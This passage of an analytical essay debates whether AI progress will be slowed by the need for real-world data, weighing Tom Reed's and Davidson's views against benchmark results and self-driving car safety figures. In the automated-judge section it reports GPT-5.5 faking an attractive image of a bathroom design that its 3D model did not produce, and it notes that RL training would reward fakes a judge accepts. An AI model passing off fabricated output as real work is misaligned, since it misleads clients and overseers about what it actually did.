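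The Epoch AI group wants experiments to settle such questions. A company could give researchers randomly chosen computing budgets and compare how much they discover. It could test whether improvements found in small training runs also work in large ones. It could also vary the training text and the training recipe separately, as Patel and Han did with small models, to see how much software progress comes from data. The group accepts that some of these experiments would be impractical, since a test at frontier scale costs as much as a frontier training run.

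None of those experiments would directly test Davidson's assumption that the handicap stays constant. To test it, researchers would have to give agents a method invented after their training, then another that builds on it, and so on, and measure how much more practice and computation each one needs than a well-documented method. AI companies could start collecting this information now, as their agents begin to work with methods that other agents have invented.

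## Tom Reed's argument that AI needs data from practice in the world

Even if AI improved itself very quickly, it could end up superb at AI research and mediocre at most other work. Tom Reed, a former researcher at the AI governance institute GovAI, expects something like this. In a May 2026 essay, he argues that a data centre full of automated researchers, largely cut off from the rest of the economy, would not learn to cure Alzheimer's or manage a Fortune 500 company. He says AI would have to attempt such work in the real world and learn from the results, which is slow and expensive.

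Reed's title, *The Goodhart Singularity*, refers to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it. He thinks an isolated AI would keep raising its scores on its own tests and appear to approach superintelligence, but the gains would not carry over to anything outside the lab.

### Practice and missing records

Reed starts with the observation that AI's abilities are uneven. He thinks models get good at what they have practised and lack a general intelligence that improves every skill at once. As evidence, he cites Mechanize, which builds reinforcement learning (RL) environments and describes an engineer spending a week on each one to fix a single observed failure in a frontier model. If RL generalised well, he says, AI companies would have demonstrated it by now.

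Reed next argues that AI companies lack the data their models would need to practise most jobs. The internet has a great deal of writing about running a company but hardly any decision-by-decision records of someone doing it. Reed compares training on such writing to training AlphaZero on chess commentary instead of games. Code is the main exception, because the text programmers write is the work itself. He guesses that if the internet had never existed, the same progress in AI coding would have required tens of billions of hours of human labour. He thinks AI is in that position now for most tasks.

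Better sample efficiency would then not help, because even a learner that needs a thousand times less data still needs some. But there is usually some relevant data. Models are trained on textbooks, manuals and memoirs, and people also learn a lot from these before they start a job. One of Reed's examples is the card game Dominion, which Claude can write about much better than it can play. A person who had only read strategy guides would probably lose the first few games too, then improve over an evening. How much practice a learner needs after reading depends on its sample efficiency, so sample efficiency still matters even if Reed's premise is right.

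In the ARC-AGI-3 results, which came out after his essay, frontier models learned unfamiliar games in fewer moves than people. This also counts somewhat against him here, though the games had fixed rules and no opponents.

### What simulations leave out

Reed doubts that an AI making its own practice material, as AlphaZero did, could tell whether the practice was working. He points out that human maintainers would reject almost half of the SWE-bench coding solutions that automatic graders accept.

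The Remote Labor Index, a benchmark made of real freelance projects, tests this in more detail. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes an automated judge that opened an AI's work and a professional's work in the appropriate software and decided whether a client would accept the AI's version. The researchers adjusted the judge until it gave four older models the same average success rate as human evaluators did, 3.3%. They then used it to evaluate two newer models.

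| Model | Accepted by human judges | Accepted by the automated judge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% |

In one project, GPT-5.5 had to redesign a bathroom. Its 3D model was crude, so it used an image generator to fake an attractive picture of the finished room. A judge that can't reliably operate 3D software won't notice that the picture didn't come from the 3D model.

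Automated researchers who trusted this judge would have overestimated their newest models' success by a factor of two to three. But the judge still ranked the models in nearly the right order, and researchers searching for better methods mostly need to know which of two models is better. The ranking might no longer be accurate if a company used the judge as a verifier in RL, because training would then reward the model for every fake the judge accepted.

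Reed's deeper objection, which he calls Hayekian after the economist Friedrich Hayek, is that some information doesn't exist until people act. Even an arbitrarily intelligent simulator couldn't determine how customers will respond to a new product, because they haven't responded yet. He compares this to Twilight Imperium, a twelve-hour board game. He spends weeks preparing for it, but by about the fifth minute he usually can't use his plans to predict what will happen.

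This seems right about particular outcomes, but human experts lack the same information. A good entrepreneur entering a new market doesn't know what will sell either, and succeeds by quickly noticing what sells and changing course. To outperform the entrepreneur, an AI would need the same ability to adjust and some contact with customers, but not necessarily years of earlier deployment in the same market. Hayek's point is stronger against forecasts in which AI plans everything inside a data centre and then carries it out without a mistake.

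### Unrecorded skill in AI research

In the essay, Reed mostly grants that AI can automate AI research and disputes what would follow. He went further in an interview with Transformer, saying that the need for data will also slow the intelligence explosion. He argues that AI research requires many skills that take real experience to learn, such as designing experiments, coordinating dozens of lines of research and running enormous computing clusters. Much of the knowledge is in individual people's heads or depends on studies nobody has run. He expects automated researchers to be especially weak at inventing new paradigms.

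This claim needs its own support because the argument about isolation doesn't apply to it. Davidson points out that an AI company that automates its own research already has access to the real work. Reed acknowledges in a footnote that Anthropic benefits from being its own customer for coding. His list of skills also includes making chips, which a software intelligence explosion doesn't require.

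Reed's argument about research taste is stronger, and Davidson partly agrees with it. Davidson also thinks missing data could significantly delay the automation of AI research. They disagree more about what happens after that research is automated.

### Whether learning algorithms carry over

Davidson answers arguments like Reed's by distinguishing a trained network from the algorithm that trained it. A network trained on chess can't play Go, but the AlphaZero algorithm learned both games. Engineers developed the transformer for text, and it now also handles images, sound and robot control. Human learning evolved for life on the savanna, and people also use it to do string theory. Forethought's article therefore predicts that automated researchers will look for one very efficient learning method, which could then learn each job from about as much experience as a person needs.

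Davidson thinks the researchers could do this in several ways. He is unsure whether training from scratch will become as efficient as human learning, but he has more hope for in-context learning, particularly if models can store and reuse their internal representations instead of only words. Models could also practise on synthetic versions of real work, or the researchers could look for a new paradigm.

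His examples show that an algorithm can work in a new field, but not all of them show that it stays efficient there. AlphaZero worked on Go but still needed 21 million games. The human example is better, because people efficiently learn many subjects that evolution never prepared them for. But human learning evolved in a physical and social world and later turned out to work on symbols. An algorithm tuned in a data centre would have to make the opposite move, from tasks it can restart instantly to ones where a mistake may ruin materials or hurt somebody.

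Davidson proposes checking for this in advance. Researchers would develop a method on coding and mathematics, then test whether an AI can also use it to learn World of Warcraft, specialised accounting software and badly designed government computer systems. They would include a few physical tasks and repeat the process until they found a method that transferred well. Evolution involved no test for transfer, so AI companies should be able to do better.

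The plan is sensible but vulnerable to a version of Goodhart's law. Each time the researchers choose the method that does best on the test tasks, they are tuning to those tasks, so they would need a steady supply of new ones. Success across very different digital tasks is also weak evidence that a method can handle difficulties that no digital task has, such as a machine part that wears out, so the few physical tasks would matter a great deal.

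Reed makes a similar objection to the idea that automated researchers could perfect continual learning, in which a system keeps learning as it works. He doubts they could tell a good algorithm from a bad one without a diverse set of real problems. That seems correct, but a company could assemble such a set without first deploying AI throughout the economy. A few hundred problems might be enough to choose an algorithm, even if they would be far too few to teach an AI every job.

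Some early evidence also suggests that models trained mainly on digital material can design physical things that work. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the models designed three working electronic devices from scratch during testing. But electronics is an easy case, because engineers have documented it thoroughly and can simulate most circuits accurately.

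### Recording people at work

Even a good learning algorithm would need data to learn from. Davidson suggests that, for each job, 1,000 people could record their screens and wear head cameras. In four months, this would capture about 300 years of experience.

If a person takes three years to become good at the job, the recordings contain about a hundred times as much experience as that person needed, so they would be enough even for an AI that needed a hundred times as much experience as a person. If the AI needed 50,000 times as much, as today's models do for words, the recordings would not be nearly enough. So the plan works only if automated researchers have already closed most of the data gap, which Davidson assumes.

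The 300 years would also come in four-month pieces, so no single recording could show both a manager deciding to build a factory and the factory's first year of production. Old emails and company documents would fill in some of this, and the people recorded could be at different stages of similar projects. But the outcome of slow work is often the most useful thing to learn from, and recording more people doesn't make it arrive sooner.

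Watching a job is also different from practising it. Dreamer 4, the Minecraft agent, rarely found diamonds even after learning from recordings and practising in a simulator. A much better algorithm would presumably learn more from the same recordings, but it would probably still have to make some mistakes of its own on the real job.

Reed concedes that an AI company could build factories and pay the workers to wear cameras and motion sensors, but he replies that the pace would then depend on the company's involvement in the real economy. The task might also change as AI takes over parts of it, making the recordings out of date. In the interview, he imagined every employee of the chipmaker TSMC wearing a camera, narrating the work and answering the AI's questions. He suspects it would take months of recordings just to begin and that the first attempt would fail. Working out how to use such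 unfamiliar data would take longer still, and he thinks delays like these could add several years.

Transformer also reports that recordings of experts are probably too unstructured for current training methods. Davidson answers that people learn from messy data all the time, so an AI that learns as efficiently as a person could too. Reed and Davidson therefore both expect companies to collect data from real work, and disagree mainly about how many rounds of data collection they will need.

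### Whether firms would share their data

Much of the most valuable data belongs to companies that have good reasons to keep it to themselves. If a manufacturer lets an AI company train on its records, the resulting model could help the manufacturer's competitors. Davidson notes that AI companies currently win business customers by promising never to train on those customers' data.

Reed thinks money could persuade firms to share their data. A model that learned from a firm's data might be worth more to the economy than the firm could earn by keeping the data secret. An AI company could therefore offer the firm more than its expected future profits, perhaps in the AI company's own shares. Some chief executives would still refuse, because they want to run their business or hope for a better price.

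Davidson has more confidence in exclusive deals, where the AI company trains a model on one firm's data and only that firm can use it. This protects the firm's advantage, but collecting the 300 years of experience requires recordings from many employers. A firm with 20 people in a job would produce less than seven years of recordings in four months. That would be plenty for a learner as efficient as a person, but very little for one a hundred times less efficient. Davidson accepts that learning would be slower without pooling data across firms.

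Exclusive deals could also fail, because firms may not trust the AI company to keep its word and employees may resist training their replacements. Davidson expects competition to overcome most of this, because once one firm in an industry has adopted AI, the others will struggle to hold out. He guesses that AI will learn to do most work in competitive industries within a year of a software intelligence explosion. That guess leaves out many hospitals, schools and government offices, which face less competitive pressure.

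### What self-driving cars suggest

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that AI will spread that fast. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they distinguish inventing AI methods from developing products and from diffusion, the wider social process of people adopting a technology. They argue that diffusion is slow where safety is critical. In slides for the World Bank, Narayanan adds that "adoption puts a speed limit on innovation," because AI has finished learning from the internet and now needs to learn by doing. He told O'Reilly that he doesn't expect recursive self-improvement to be an exception.

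Their main example is self-driving cars. As Transformer summarises it, these improve through repeated rounds of driving and learning, somewhat like AlphaZero, but this has taken decades instead of hours because safety and practical problems slow each round.

Better sample efficiency would reduce the number of rounds needed to learn to drive, and the engineers who built today's self-driving cars didn't have it. But some of the delay comes from proving that a car is safe, which would still be necessary for a system that learns faster. American drivers have roughly one fatal crash per 100 million miles. A self-driving system that was equally dangerous would have about a 14% chance of covering 200 million miles without one, and about a 5% chance of covering 300 million. A company would therefore need about 300 million miles with no fatal crash to show with reasonable confidence that its cars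 are safer than human drivers. Minor crashes are more common and provide evidence sooner, but a major change to the software would make some of the old evidence less relevant.

The same reasoning applies to surgery or running a power station, but much less to drawing a logo, where the client can reject a bad attempt.

### Paid work on the Remote Labor Index

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) directly measures progress on work of that safer kind. It collects 240 projects, mostly from freelancers on Upwork, including architecture, product design, video and data analysis. The typical project had taken a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. An AI agent gets the client's instructions and files, and three human evaluators compare its work with the professional's. The agent succeeds if a majority think a reasonable client would accept its work as at least as good as the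 professional's.

| Agent | Projects completed successfully | Results published |
|---|---|---|
| Manus | 2.5% | October 2025 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | Mid-2026 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | Mid-2026 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | About 21% | November 2026 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% | November 2026 |

The highest score rose more than sixteenfold in about a year. Part of the increase came from a better setup for the agents. In the mid-2026 tests, the Center for AI Safety gave agents up to 24 hours per project, a computer with over 30 professional programs, and a second agent that criticised their work until it approved the work or the money ran out.

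Models still needed far more training data than any freelancer during that year, so AI can quickly become competent at paid work without learning from data as efficiently as humans do. The result also casts some doubt on Reed's premise about missing records, because finished designs and videos are common online but step-by-step records of how people made them are much rarer.

This does not refute Reed, though. AI companies were spending heavily on expert demonstrations and practice tasks at the time. These may have covered similar projects, and Reed says that is how progress happens. The agents' abilities were also as uneven as he would expect. In the mid-2026 tests, they did no worse on projects that had taken people longer. They finished some coding in minutes that would take a person hours, but still could not do some jobs that are quick for a professional, such as transcribing music.

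Mazeika and colleagues also excluded many of the jobs most relevant to Reed's argument. The benchmark includes no physical work, teamwork or conversations with clients. It also leaves out search engine optimisation, which tries to move a website up the search results, because the effects take too long to appear. A perfect score would therefore be weak evidence that AI can learn from markets that respond slowly.

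Even ordinary office work may be harder than the index suggests. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI, and none met the institute's standard for an employee. A freelance project comes with complete instructions and the necessary files, whereas an employee often has to work out what the task is.

### Months or decades

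The two sides agree on more than their forecasts suggest. Both accept that AI needs new methods, and according to Transformer, both expect some delays even after a fully general AI exists. Such an AI might, for example, have to wait 60 years to find out which medicines slow ageing. Reed doesn't think superintelligence is impossible, and he says the world will almost certainly not look remotely normal in fifty years. Davidson accepts that AI will need data from real workplaces.

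Optimists and sceptics differ over how much real-world data the new methods will require, and over how long the world will take to change once AI research is automated. The optimists forecast less than a year, while Transformer gives the sceptics' estimate as "maybe five years, maybe 20, maybe longer."

Some of that range probably reflects different kinds of work. The Remote Labor Index makes a short delay plausible for jobs that people do on a computer from clear instructions. For work where mistakes are dangerous or results take years, self-driving cars are a closer precedent, and a better learning algorithm would remove only part of the delay.
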